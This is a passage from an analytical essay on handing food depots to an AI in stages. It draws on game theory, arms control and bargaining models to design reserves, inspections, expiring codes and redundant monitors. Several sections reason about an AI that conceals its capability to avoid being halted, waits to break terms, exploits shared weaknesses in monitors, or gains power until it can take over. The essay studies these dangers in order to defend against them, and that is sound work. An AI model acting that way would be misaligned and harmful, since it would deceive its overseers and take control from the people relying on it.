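The path stops at 0.8 because, close to the best level, a little more cooperation by both players brings almost no joint gain, but a player who skips a step still keeps all the payoff it would have given up by taking it. At level c, a small step lowers a player's own payoff by c per unit. In return, the player gets the other's next step, which is worth 1 per unit but comes a period later, so it counts for δ. Once c reaches δ, further steps are not worth taking.

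However patient the players are, they stop short of the best level. But with δ = 0.99 they stop at 0.99, and Lockwood and Thomas show that the loss disappears as patience grows. Stopping short also depends on the benefits diminishing as cooperation increases. If each unit of cooperation is worth the same up to the full level, sufficiently patient players approach that level, and less patient ones never cooperate. For instance, with a cost of 0.6 per unit, a benefit of 1 and δ = 0.8, players cover 25% of the distance to the full level in the first period, 44% by the second and 58% by the third.

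Lockwood and Thomas also consider players who can reduce their cooperation a little. A player then gains more by cheating, because it can lower its cooperation instead of only holding it constant, but punishment also hurts more. When the amount of reversibility is small, the stronger punishment matters more, so the players can sustain more cooperation. With any amount of reversibility, sufficiently patient players can go to the best level immediately. At a fixed level of patience, though, players with only a little reversibility must still increase cooperation gradually.

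This is another reason to keep a fallback in a human–AI agreement. A government that can take depots back can offer the AI more from the start, because the AI has more to lose. Without a fallback, the government can only threaten to stop handing over depots, and it loses that threat once it has handed over the last one.

In the model, a party that cheats gains only by withholding its latest step, so small steps keep the temptation small. But an AI that breaks the terms can misuse every depot it already has, so its temptation grows with the total, as in the table above. Dividing the same 40 depots into smaller steps would not reduce the final temptation.

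### Where humans resemble a foreign investor

People who hand depots to an AI are in much the same position as a company that builds a factory abroad. The host government can seize the factory, no court can make the government pay, and all the company can do is stop investing. Thomas and Worrall (1990), a working paper, cites figures showing that governments in 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 foreign firms to give up their holdings between 1960 and 1976.

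*Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1994) models a contract that a foreign company and its host country could keep without a court to enforce it. The host keeps the contract only if the future investment it would lose is worth more than the output it could seize today. The company therefore invests too little at first and more over time, in some cases reaching the efficient level. The company's expected returns fall over time because a growing share of the profit goes to the host.

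A company can invest more over time by delaying its payments to the host country. Suppose the host gets 10 units a year and has a discount factor of 0.9. Its current and future payments are worth 100, so it will not seize a factory that produces up to 100 a year. If the company instead holds back the first three years' payments and pays them with interest in the fourth, the arrangement is still worth 100 to the host at the start. By the fourth year, the host's current and future payments are worth 137, so the company can safely run a factory that produces 137. Thomas and Worrall point out that if the host does not mind when it gets paid, the delay does no harm in the early years and makes later investment safer.

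An agreement with an AI could copy this by paying little in the early stages and building up a debt to the AI, which the AI forfeits if it breaks the terms. The larger the debt, though, the more tempted the government will be not to pay it. Escrow, as in the Redwood Research proposal, would take that choice away from the government.

Companies have used stages for this purpose. Thomas and Worrall report that chemical and petrochemical firms split investments into a series, even where one large plant would have been cheaper, so that they would have something new to offer when the host government pressed them. After Imperial Oil cancelled a tar sands project in Canada in 1981, it resumed the work in six stages. One executive explained that the company wanted "to make sure the incentives are still there".

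The same literature has a warning against imposing the whole punishment at once. In 1962 the US Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment, which cut off aid to any government that seized American property and did not settle within six months. The United States used it once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had nationalised the petrol distribution of three oil companies. After losing the aid, Sri Lanka nationalised almost all the other foreign petrol businesses. An AI that loses all its depots over a falsified stock record would also have nothing left to protect. Taking back only the last step is a better response to a small breach, because the AI still has the earlier steps to lose.

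The comparison with an investor is imperfect in several ways. A company that loses a factory loses money and can build elsewhere, but a country that loses its food depots cannot switch to another food supply. The host in the model needs the company to build the next factory, while an AI may need very little from people once it has enough depots. The next section discusses this shift in bargaining power. Thomas and Worrall also exclude seizures with mainly political motives, such as those after the Cuban revolution, which promises of future investment do little to deter. An AI whose aims have nothing to do with income could behave like those governments.

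Mutual dependence can help keep an agreement in place. Chisik (1998), in *Gradualism in Free Trade Agreements*, models two countries that each build export capacity suited to the other's market and cannot easily convert it back. This specialized capacity makes a trade agreement harder to start, because whichever side builds first is exposed, but easier to keep once established, because both would lose more from a trade war. The 1985 agreement between the United States and Israel phased out tariffs over ten years. In the depot example, only the government grows more dependent as the stages go on, unless the agreement gives the AI something it would also find hard to replace.

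### What happens when people try it

In the laboratory, gradual steps help people cooperate, at least when nobody profits from cheating. *One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 256 people, mostly students in Beijing, played 12 rounds in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 points and could give a fixed stake or nothing. If all four gave, each got back double the stake. If anyone held back, those who had given lost their stakes.

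Some groups played for a stake of 14 points from the beginning. Others played for 2 points for six rounds and then for 14. In the gradual condition, the stake rose by 2 points a round from 2 to 12 and then stayed at 14. Two of the 18 sessions used 12 as the top stake. Each condition had 18 groups.

| Stakes | Groups in which all four gave in the last round |
|---|---|
| High throughout | 3 of 18 (17%) |
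| Low, then a sudden jump | 6 of 18 (33%) |
| Rising gradually | 11 of 18 (61%) |

After the sudden jump, the share of players who gave fell by about 15 percentage points, but the share of successful groups fell by about 40, because a group fails if even one person holds back. Groups that had failed once rarely recovered. However, the evidence that gradual steps beat a low start followed by a jump is fairly weak. Over the last six rounds, the difference had a p-value of 0.06, with only 18 groups on each side.

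After the 12 rounds, Ye and colleagues shuffled everyone into new groups, and the trust built in the gradual condition carried over only briefly. In the first round with the new groups, 86% of the players from the gradual condition gave, compared with 74% of the rest, but the difference had disappeared by the second round.

In this game a player does best by giving when the others give, so the only obstacle is doubt about what they will do. Gradual steps remove that doubt, and would do the same for an AI that wanted to keep the terms but feared that people would not. An AI that gains from a violation has different incentives. Ye and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Samuelson, in which people played two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, where a player gains by cheating. Starting small again worked best, but cooperation was low in the high-stake round.

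In *Irreversibility and Monitoring in Dynamic Games*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2023) had pairs of players repeatedly decide how much to put into a shared project that benefits both, a setup known as a public goods game. Pairs did worse when they could not take back their contributions. They gave less in the early periods, as Lockwood and Thomas's theory would suggest, and if one player gave more than the other in the first period, the gap tended to last. When players could not observe each other's contributions accurately, they gave less throughout, because those willing to match the other player no longer knew how much that player had given.

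The lasting gap suggests asking the AI for its most important concessions, such as open records and unannounced counts, in the first stage, because records that start closed may stay closed. It is more troubling that Lockwood and Thomas assume each player sees everything the other does. Gueron (2015), in *Failure of gradualism under imperfect monitoring*, drops that assumption in a similar game of irreversible contributions and finds that gradual cooperation can break down. A government that cannot see a hidden violation faces the same problem, which is one more reason to tie each stage to drills and hand counts, whose results people can observe for themselves.

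### A staged plan between states

The most detailed staged plan for an agreement about AI is a draft treaty between states, with no AI as a party. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The treaty would have the United States, China and as many other states as possible stop work towards superintelligence, limit the training of AI systems, and place AI chips under monitoring.

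An appendix sketches six stages:

1. The two governments declare principles, including no first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin to share information.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of very large training runs.
3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways to verify how chips are used.
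4. They put the limits into force.
5. The world uses the time to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. It builds superintelligence safely.

The order is sensible because the governments test the verification before anyone has to rely on it. But the sketch has no durations, no tests for moving from one stage to the next, and no way to return to an earlier one. Scher and colleagues call it a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

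The draft's timetable for registering chips is much closer to a working design. It sorts clusters of chips by size, measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work. The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, and a larger cluster could break that limit sooner.

| Cluster size | Time it needs to reach the banned amount | Deadline for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
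| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Each cluster's deadline depends on how long it would need to do harm, so monitoring reaches most clusters at about the moment they could first break the limit. A cluster of 100,000 chips could break it in under three hours, so the largest clusters need attention before the treaty starts. By the same principle, the government should hand over the village stores first and the port silos last, and crews who have to take depots back should start with the port silos.

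The draft also lets a state leave, but the state must give 12 months' notice and help remove or permanently disable all its monitored chips. It would end up with less than it had when it signed, so leaving would be a punishment in Iklé's terms. Scher and colleagues admit that such barriers are hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building bombs despite sanctions. They suggest stronger options, including switches that would let each side shut down the other's chips, and chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences.

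The expiring licence would suit the depots. Each lock could accept the AI's code only until the end of the stage, after which the AI would need a new code from the ministry. If ministers were divided, distracted or unsure of the evidence, the AI's authority would lapse without anyone having to revoke it. This works only if the AI cannot issue codes itself and the managers are ready to run the depots on the day the codes expire. If the managers are not ready, ministers will renew the codes every time to keep the depots open.

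## When each stage makes the AI stronger

By the fourth stage of the handover, the AI is much better able to break the terms than when it agreed to them. In the invented depot numbers, with trained crews but no locks, a violation has a 33% chance of success when the AI has ten depots and a 76% chance when it has forty. With the higher chance of success, the AI can demand more. The government can foresee this before it hands over the first depot, and may decide not to start the handover.

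### Why a rising power cannot promise restraint

Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and they use it to explain wars. War destroys things that both sides want, so there is almost always some division of the prize that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives one reason why governments that know this still go to war. A state whose power is rising cannot bind itself to keep today's terms once it is stronger, so its rival may prefer to fight before then.

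In his model, states A and B divide a prize worth 1 a year. Each year A proposes a division, and B accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins a war gets the whole prize every year afterwards. A's chance of winning is p₁ this year and p₂, which is higher, from next year on. Whatever A offers now, B will attack this year if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is what a war costs B, and δ is again how much a payoff next year counts compared with the same payoff now.

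Suppose that A is the AI and B the government, that the AI's chance of winning rises from 33% to 76%, that δ is 0.9, and that a conflict costs the government one unit, the value of all the depots for a year. If the government fights now, it has a 67% chance of a prize worth 10 units, minus the cost of 1, for an expected value of 5.7 units. If it waits, next year the AI will demand the most the government would give up to avoid a fight, leaving the government 0.14 units a year. Even if the AI let the government have everything this year, waiting would be worth only about 2.3 units.

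B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. Neither side has misjudged the other. Fearon's main example is 1914, when German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but everyone would have known that nobody could enforce the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but was not enough to cause the war by itself.

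A concession can also shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. The two countries then fought a war that, according to Fearon, both wanted to avoid. A depot is like one of those islands because each depot the AI takes helps it take the next.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found one mechanism behind both cases. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts, within a single period, by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. If fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize and both sides are patient, this happens when the rising side's chance of winning jumps by more than d/(1 − d). If a conflict would destroy 20% of what the depots are worth, the threshold is 25 percentage points. Going from ten depots to forty at once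 would raise the AI's chance of winning by 43 points, so the government should refuse. If the AI gained the same thirty depots in three steps of ten, each step would raise its chance by less than 20 points, and the government would accept each step.

Small steps avoid a fight, but they do not protect the weaker side. Powell describes a later result by Fearon about bargaining over territory that itself brings military power. If a small concession shifts the odds of winning only slightly, the two sides never fight. Instead, the rising side keeps demanding the most that the other would give up to avoid a fight, and its odds improve each time.

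Suppose that the AI's chance of winning a conflict always equals its share of the 100 depots, that δ is 0.9, and that a conflict would cost the government three years' worth of all the depots. Under Powell's equation, the AI then gains three depots each round, so if it starts with 40, it has 70 after ten rounds. A 30% chance of winning everything back is then worth no more to the government than the cost of a conflict, so the AI can ask for the other 30 depots at once and end up with all of them without breaking any term of the agreement.

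### Why the problem may be worse with an AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to conflict between people and AI. He considers AIs with roughly human-level power that reason strategically and want things people do not want. He expects their power to grow for three reasons. Developers can improve AI systems fairly predictably by training them with more data and computing power. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as systems grew. And AIs may increasingly help improve AIs, which could make progress much faster.

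Sudden jumps matter most, because rational parties can often handle gradual change by bargaining. A fast shift also leaves the declining side less time to find allies or reach a settlement. But the evidence for jumps isn't strong enough to support the argument. It comes from scores on test questions, and Goldstein points out that nobody knows how to convert such scores into a chance of winning a conflict.

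That uncertainty creates a separate danger, since two sides that disagree about their odds of winning may find no deal that both prefer to fighting. There is no record of earlier conflicts between people and AIs to learn from, and people may also be overconfident because they think of an AI as a tool that cannot resist them.

An off-switch and permission for the AI to improve itself are two of the things people would most want to negotiate, and both are sources of power. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either, because even a little self-improvement would give the AI a little more power. The depot codes that expire at the end of each stage are a kind of off-switch, so the more depots an AI has, the more reason it has to resist the codes. A government that wants the codes should install them before the first stage.

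His remedies include better measurement of what AIs can do, limits on how fast their capabilities grow, and more trade between people and AIs. He leaves out AIs that are dramatically stronger than people. Such an AI would lose almost nothing in a conflict, so it would have no reason to bargain. During a long handover, an AI that keeps improving could become stronger than the ones he studies.

### What an AI that does not care would leave people

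How far the terms can slide depends on what people can still withhold or damage. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models a bargain between humanity and an AI over one unit of resources. People get a share x, and the AI uses the rest for a goal of its own. If it cares nothing for people, it gives up resources only for something in return, and three quantities decide the outcome:

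- θ is the AI's independence, the fraction of its output that it could still produce without people. Without them it would lose 1 − θ.
- γ is the damage people could do to the AI if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its full output.
- x_h is the share of resources that would leave people as well off as they were before AI. It is less than 1 because AI makes resources more productive in human hands.

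If bargaining fails, the AI gets θ − γ of its full output. If it agrees, it gets 1 − x, so it will never accept leaving people more than 1 − θ + γ. People can therefore be better off than before AI only if

x_h < (1 − θ) + γ

The two terms on the right measure the two sources of human leverage, the AI's dependence on people and the damage people can do to it. Suppose AI makes resources three times as productive, so that people need only a third of them to be as well off as before. If the AI would lose 20% of its output without people and another 20% in a conflict, the terms sum to 0.4, which is more than a third, so an acceptable agreement exists. If the AI then doubles its output while people can do only the same damage as before, γ falls to 0.1 and the sum to 0.3. That is less than a third, so no agreement that the AI would accept leaves people as well off as they were.

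Capability does not appear in the condition, because a more capable AI's gains from refusing a deal and from accepting one rise in the same proportion. Capability matters only if it changes how much the AI needs people or the relative size of the damage they can do. A government watching its depots should therefore consider both how capable the AI is and how much of the AI's power, repairs and grain still comes through people.

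Even when the condition holds, people may not get that much. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameter values. An agreement that benefited both sides was possible in 62% of them, but an uncaring AI would have made such an agreement in only 37%, because in the other cases where one was possible, it could bargain the human share down too far. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

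As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, people get either what they would have without a deal or what the AI must give them to keep them useful, whichever is larger. This is a strong argument for a fallback, because trained managers, spare locks and reserve grain raise what people would have without a deal, and so raise the least that the AI can offer them.

People also have leverage only if the AI cannot replace them. If the AI can buy grain from any of a hundred identical farms, the farms will undercut one another until each is no better off than without a deal. They could keep their leverage by selling through one ministry.

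Mohseni proves these results for his model. He assumes, but does not show, that as an AI becomes more capable it will need people less, lose relatively less from conflict with them, bargain harder and be able to hurt them more. He also shows that once an AI needs nobody and has nothing to fear, people keep their old standard of living only if the AI cares about them. The care required approaches perfect alignment as capability grows, but only if the AI's desire for resources has no limit, an assumption he grants could be false.

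### Whether the AI would rather keep trading

A strong AI may still do better by keeping the agreement. Salib and Goldstein start from a prisoner's dilemma in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. People want to switch off an AI that uses resources for goals they do not share, the AI wants to stop them, and each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does. A contract in which both promise not to destroy each other would not help, because the destroyed side could not sue. Salib and Goldstein instead propose many exchanges small enough for ordinary courts to enforce, such as computing power in return for a cancer cure. Each exchange makes both sides better off, and a side that attacked would lose all the later ones.

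This argument is persuasive for an AI that still needs people, but it weakens as that need declines. Without a threat of damage, the AI will give up at most 1 − θ of its output for human cooperation, and that share falls to zero as the AI becomes independent. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans" (quoted in Mohseni). They also think human work will stay valuable for longer than many people expect, and if they are right, trade would postpone this problem.

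Repetition alone does not make cooperation safe either. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. However long they expect to live near each other, neither can deter the other by threatening to retaliate, because a dead man cannot retaliate. Trade gives an AI a reason not to attack only if it prefers many years of exchange to one safe victory.

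Mohseni answers several other reasons for optimism:

- Competition between AIs would raise what they offer people, but never above 1 − θ, because no AI pays more for human help than it is worth.
- Economic growth would make people cheap to support, but an uncaring AI would still have no reason to support them.
- An AI that needs nobody might leave people alone. Mohseni agrees that they would then lose nothing. But an AI that outbids them for land and energy harms them without attacking anyone.
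- Laws could protect people after they lose their leverage, but somebody has to enforce the laws. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on how much that AI cares about them.
- Very unequal partners do coexist in nature, as cells do with their mitochondria. Mohseni replies that the stronger partner either still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

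### When people stop too early

People who expect worse terms later may refuse to develop an AI further, even if both sides would gain from continuing. Mohseni models this in two periods. After the first, people can halt development and keep the terms they have. If they continue, the AI becomes more capable and more independent, and the two sides bargain again. People halt whenever the second bargain would give them less than the first.

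He proves that if people would halt at some level of AI independence and bargaining power, they would also halt at any higher level. He also proves that a binding early promise removes the waste. If the AI can commit in the first period to a share for the second, people halt only when no later division would be better for both than halting.

In his worked example, people halt wastefully in 65% of the later situations he considers if the AI has no concern for them. If the AI gives human welfare a weight of 0.8 out of 1, that rises to 86%, because its first-period terms are so good that people have more to lose by continuing. The waste disappears only when the weight reaches just above 0.995. These figures depend heavily on the values he chose, but the example shows why moderate goodwill may not reassure people.

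In the depot example, a wasteful halt would mean that the government stops at ten depots even though the AI could run forty better and would be happy to share the gain. The government stops because it expects the AI to renegotiate the terms once it has forty.

### Why even a well-meaning AI might hide its ability

A government might plan to halt the handover if tests show that the AI has become highly capable. Mohseni shows that this rule can defeat itself. In his model, an AI may be highly capable or not and misaligned or not, and neither tells people anything about the other. People would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, because the risk that it is misaligned outweighs what they would gain from a good one. The AI can hide its ability at a cost ζ, and the test exposes the deception with probability η. If people let the AI continue, it gains V, and if they halt it, it gets nothing.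 All capable AIs will hide if

ζ < (1 − η)V

provided that highly capable AIs are not too common. With V = 10, ζ = 1 and a test that catches half of all attempts, the right side is 5, so every capable AI hides. The test would have to catch about 90% of attempts before hiding stopped paying.

An AI that cares about people has slightly more reason to hide its ability than one that doesn't, because it also values the good it would do them by continuing. A government that catches an AI hiding its ability therefore learns that the AI is capable, but not whether it is misaligned. Researchers have already made language models deliberately underperform on capability tests, so concealment is possible. This doesn't show that an AI would choose to conceal its ability for the reason in the model.

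### What ten clean stages prove

If capability tests are unreliable, a government may prefer to judge an AI by its conduct. Suppose that before the first stage it thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI would break the terms if it could, and that such an AI would nevertheless keep them in any given stage 80% of the time. An honest AI always keeps them. After n clean stages, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the AI is a violator:

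0.2 × 0.8ⁿ / (0.2 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.8)

After ten stages this is about 2.6%, but that figure assumes violators don't wait for later stages. If every possible violator is patient and never breaks the terms early, the 0.8 in 0.8ⁿ becomes 1 and the probability stays at 20% however many stages pass. The middle column of the table assumes that half are patient.

| Clean stages | No violator is patient | Half are patient | All are patient |
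|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 18.4% | 20% |
| 5 | 7.6% | 14.2% | 20% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 12.2% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 11.2% | 20% |

When half of violators are patient, the probability that the AI is a violator never falls below 11.1%. A clean record helps rule out careless violators, but after ten stages about 90% of the remaining risk comes from patient ones, who are the most dangerous.

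The calculation also assumes that inspectors find every violation. If they find only half, an impatient violator appears clean in 90% of stages instead of 80%. Ten stages that look clean then reduce the probability that the AI is such a violator to 8% instead of 2.6%.

AIs that wait before violating an agreement may not be rare. The planning AI in the last section keeps the terms for three years before it breaks them, so its compliance in the first three stages doesn't show whether it will comply in the fourth. This is also unfair to an honest AI, which cannot distinguish itself from a patient violator by behaving well.

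Fearon's account of signals between states suggests a better kind of evidence. A signal is informative only if the type of state that would like to fake it would lose too much by sending it. An AI waiting to violate the agreement gives up almost nothing by keeping the terms for a year. It would give up part of its chance of winning later if it helped the managers cut recovery from 15 days to five, while an honest AI would lose nothing by helping. The government would still have to time the managers itself.

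### Setting the terms of the last stage first

The government should negotiate the last stage before it hands over the first depot, while it can still refuse the whole arrangement. The agreement can then fix the maximum number of depots, the payment at each stage and what happens after a violation. Mohseni warns that a commitment device has to bind a party that may later outthink whoever enforces it. A written clause will not do that, so the government should rely on locks, expiring codes and money in escrow that the AI cannot reach. These should be working before the first stage begins.

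The AI could also give up some of the strength it gains at each stage. Fearon notes that in the old European balance of power, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains, which gave them less reason to attack. For every ten depots it receives, the AI could pay for ten reserve depots under a separate operator. The country could then withstand the loss of ten more depots, and the tolerable detection time would stay the same.

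With that rule, the AI's chance of success would stay at 33% instead of rising to 76%. Violating the terms would be worth 329 units to it at every stage, and keeping them would be worth between 344 and 400. An AI with those values would have no reason to wait for the fourth stage.

Capability tests can inform a decision to hand over more, but they should not determine it. The government can time its own managers and count its own reserves, and an AI cannot fail those tests on purpose to look harmless. The government should also reduce what an AI loses by being honest. In Mohseni's model, an AI that reveals its ability gets nothing. If it could instead keep its present depots and payments, worth W, it would hide its ability only if (1 − η)(V − W) were larger than ζ. With the numbers above, an AI that keeps at least 8 of the 10 units has no reason to hide. That offer is safe only if people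 could still take back the present stage from a highly capable AI.

The last step should be as reversible as the first. A patient violator will wait for the last step, because the government then has nothing further to offer. Ten years without a violation do not justify sending the crews home or halving the inspections. With the trained crews and the locks, but without the extra reserves, the government can reverse a violation by an AI that holds up to 56 depots. If the government cannot make the transfer of the 57th reversible, it should keep that depot.

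## Redundancy and whether it is independent

Redundancy means having more than one independent system, operator or reserve for the same job. Each reserve depot lets the country withstand the loss of one more depot, which raises the point of no return, N. But if the AI pays for ten reserve depots whenever it receives ten more depots, the country is safer only if the AI cannot take over the reserves too.

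Suppose, again with invented numbers, that other operators run 30 reserve depots. N rises from 100 to 130, so an AI that starts with 40 depots and takes two a day needs 45 days to reach N instead of 30. If trained crews can recover the depots in 15 days, the tolerable detection time rises from 5 days to 20, and the inspectors need 18. If 18 days is only their average, the chance that they detect a violation too late falls from 76% to 33%.

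Now suppose the operator of the reserves is a copy of the same AI. The AI then effectively holds 70 depots and reaches the point of no return in (130 − 70)/2 = 30 days, so the country has gained no time by building 30 depots.

### Four kinds of spare

| Form of redundancy | What it changes | What could defeat it along with the main system |
|---|---|---|
| Depots under an AI from another developer | Raises N | Similar training data, the same data centre, or a deal between the two AIs |
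| Depots that people run by hand | Raises N | The same suppliers, lorries or phone lines, or managers who are out of practice |
| Regions with separate operators and supplies | Limits how far one violation can spread | One grain port or one software supplier for every region |
| Several institutions that can order a recovery | Makes it likelier that somebody responds in time | One report, written by the AI, that all of them read |

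Dividing the depots into regions can limit how many the AI reaches, as well as add time. If the AI cannot reach beyond a region of 90 depots, it never gets to 100, however long the inspectors take. People in that region might still go hungry, so the other regions need enough grain and lorries to supply them, and those lorries must not depend on the AI's schedules.

Separate institutions raise a different problem, because each can also be wrong. Suppose three institutions judge independently, and each fails to act on 20% of real violations and orders a recovery in 10% of false alarms.

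| Who can order the recovery | Real violations that go unanswered | False alarms that lead to a recovery |
|---|---|---|
| One institution | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 27% |
| Any two of three | 10% | 2.8% |

If a false alarm triggers a recovery, crews enter the depots of an honest AI, which would see this as a breach by the government. A sensible compromise would let any one institution block new transfers, since a block is easy to undo, but require two to agree before crews take depots back.

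### Trading reserves against inspection

The engineer Jerome Wiesner, then a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, worked out an arms-control version of this idea in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*. He proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union first cut their arsenals to a limited number of well-protected missiles. Neither side could then gain much by hiding a few more, because a surprise attack would have to destroy nearly all of the other side's missiles to prevent retaliation.

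In Wiesner's example, each side keeps 200 missiles in concrete shelters, and an attacker would need about 1,000 missiles for a 90% chance of leaving no more than ten. A rough check gives a similar result. If each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target, firing five at each target leaves about one in 32 intact, or six of the 200. Beyond its own 200 permitted missiles, the attacker would have to build about 800 more in secret, and Wiesner thought that even a modest inspection effort would notice.

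The need for inspection rises as the reserves shrink. Wiesner cited estimates that inspectors who relied on physical evidence alone could be wrong about past nuclear production by 50 to 500 large weapons. If each side kept only 20 missiles, an attacker would need 100 to have the same five-to-one ratio and would have to hide 80 of them. A stockpile error could easily conceal their warheads. Wiesner therefore wanted to begin with perhaps 100 to 400 large weapons on each side and a small inspection effort, then cut the weapons as the inspectors proved reliable.

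The depots follow the same relation. The table assumes the trained crews and shows how quickly, on average, inspectors would have to notice violations to be too late only 5% of the time.

| Reserve depots | Time to no return | Average detection time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 days | 1.7 days |
| 30 | 45 days | 6.7 days |
| 100 | 80 days | 18 days |
| 200 | 130 days | 35 days |

A government that starts with large reserves can therefore ask for less access to the AI's records at first, and for more later if it wants to reduce the reserves. Wiesner saw the same advantage for the Soviet Union, which feared that inspectors would spy for the other side.

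SIPRI supports the general point but doubts that anyone can turn it into an exact standard. Its analysis defines the risk of a violation as the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the harm it would do. Physicists can estimate how likely a network of seismographs is to detect a secret nuclear test. But they cannot say whether a government should insist on a 90% chance of detection or settle for 30% on the theory that this would deter cheating, because that depends on how hostile the parties are and what a successful test would be worth. Reserves reduce the harm, which makes a mediocre chance of detection easier to accept.

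Small arsenals are also harder to inspect. In *Low Number Verification Challenges*, Booker and Benz (2011) expect new problems at each step as arsenals shrink from 1,000 weapons to hundreds and then to tens. Even at 1,000, where the United States and Russia could build on their existing treaty, inspectors would have to decide whether to count stored and short-range weapons, and would need closer access to the warheads. An AI agreement with almost no reserves would similarly need near-perfect inspection.

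Wiesner's plan also included a precaution that suits a staged handover. Early on, the two sides would put surplus weapons in internationally supervised depots, so that the owners could get them back if the later stages fell through. The two sides would destroy the weapons only after each had accepted the other's good faith. A government that replaces its old lorries and mechanical locks could likewise store them for a few years before selling them.

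The 200 protected missiles in Wiesner's plan provided redundancy only as long as no single invention could defeat them all. An effective missile defence would have made them all useless at once, so he wanted the agreement to ban such defences.

### When failures share a cause

The usual argument for redundancy relies on multiplying probabilities. If each of three systems fails 5% of the time when people need it, and the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or once in 8,000 occasions.

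Reliability engineers distrust this figure because one fire, flood or faulty part can disable every copy. In the 1970s, engineers who studied nuclear reactor safety introduced the beta-factor model to allow for this. It assumes that a fraction β of each system's failures comes from a cause that disables all of them. If p is the probability that one system fails and n is the number of systems, the probability that all fail is approximately

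βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

With p = 0.05 and β = 0.1, three systems fail together with probability 0.005 + 0.00009, or about once in 200 occasions. That is roughly 40 times as often as if their failures were independent.

| Number of systems | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0070 |
| 3 | 0.000125 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.000006 | 0.0050 |

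A second system is well worth having, but a fourth reduces the risk by almost nothing. With three systems, halving β to 0.05 cuts the risk to about 0.0026, which is lower than any number of extra copies could bring it without reducing β. A government with money for a fourth operator should probably spend it on giving the first three separate suppliers, fuel and phone lines.

Even this is too optimistic for a deliberate violation. Unlike a fire, an AI that plans to take the depots can look for the cable they all share. If it finds a weakness common to every reserve, β is effectively 1 when it attacks.

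### Separately written programs make the same mistakes

One way to try to avoid shared faults is to have different people build each system from scratch. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Working alone from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

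Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 130 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. A later analysis of the faults found that different programmers had made equivalent errors of logic, and that some unrelated errors caused failures on the same unusual inputs.

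Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of the technique, objected that the experiment did not follow the development rules he recommended for keeping versions different. Even with the programs as written, redundancy would have helped. Three of them deciding by majority vote would on average have failed about 19 times less often than a single program. If their failures had been independent, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

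Language models from different companies may have more in common than the students did, since companies train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so chance alone would give 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

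Another 2025 paper, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Models acting as graders favoured models that made mistakes like their own. A government that uses a second AI to check the first one's stock records would face both problems.

This evidence is limited because some test questions have wrong answer keys, so good models that all choose the correct answer would seem to share an error. The tests also measure knowledge, not aims. Two AIs could make the same arithmetic mistake and still be unwilling to help each other take over a depot, or they could make different mistakes and cooperate in a takeover. Either way, coming from different companies is weak evidence that two AIs are independent.

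The government can itself measure part of the overlap by planting false stock records and recording which systems miss each one. Suppose that three checkers each miss 5% and a tenth of those misses share a cause, as in the model above. All three will miss about one false record in 200. In a trial with 200 planted records, there would still be a 36% chance that no record got past all three, so that result would prove little. The government would need about 590 records for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that all three miss. It should also vary the planted errors and copy them from real frauds, because a checker that recognises a test could pass it and still let a real falsehood through.

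### Monitors that come from the group they monitor

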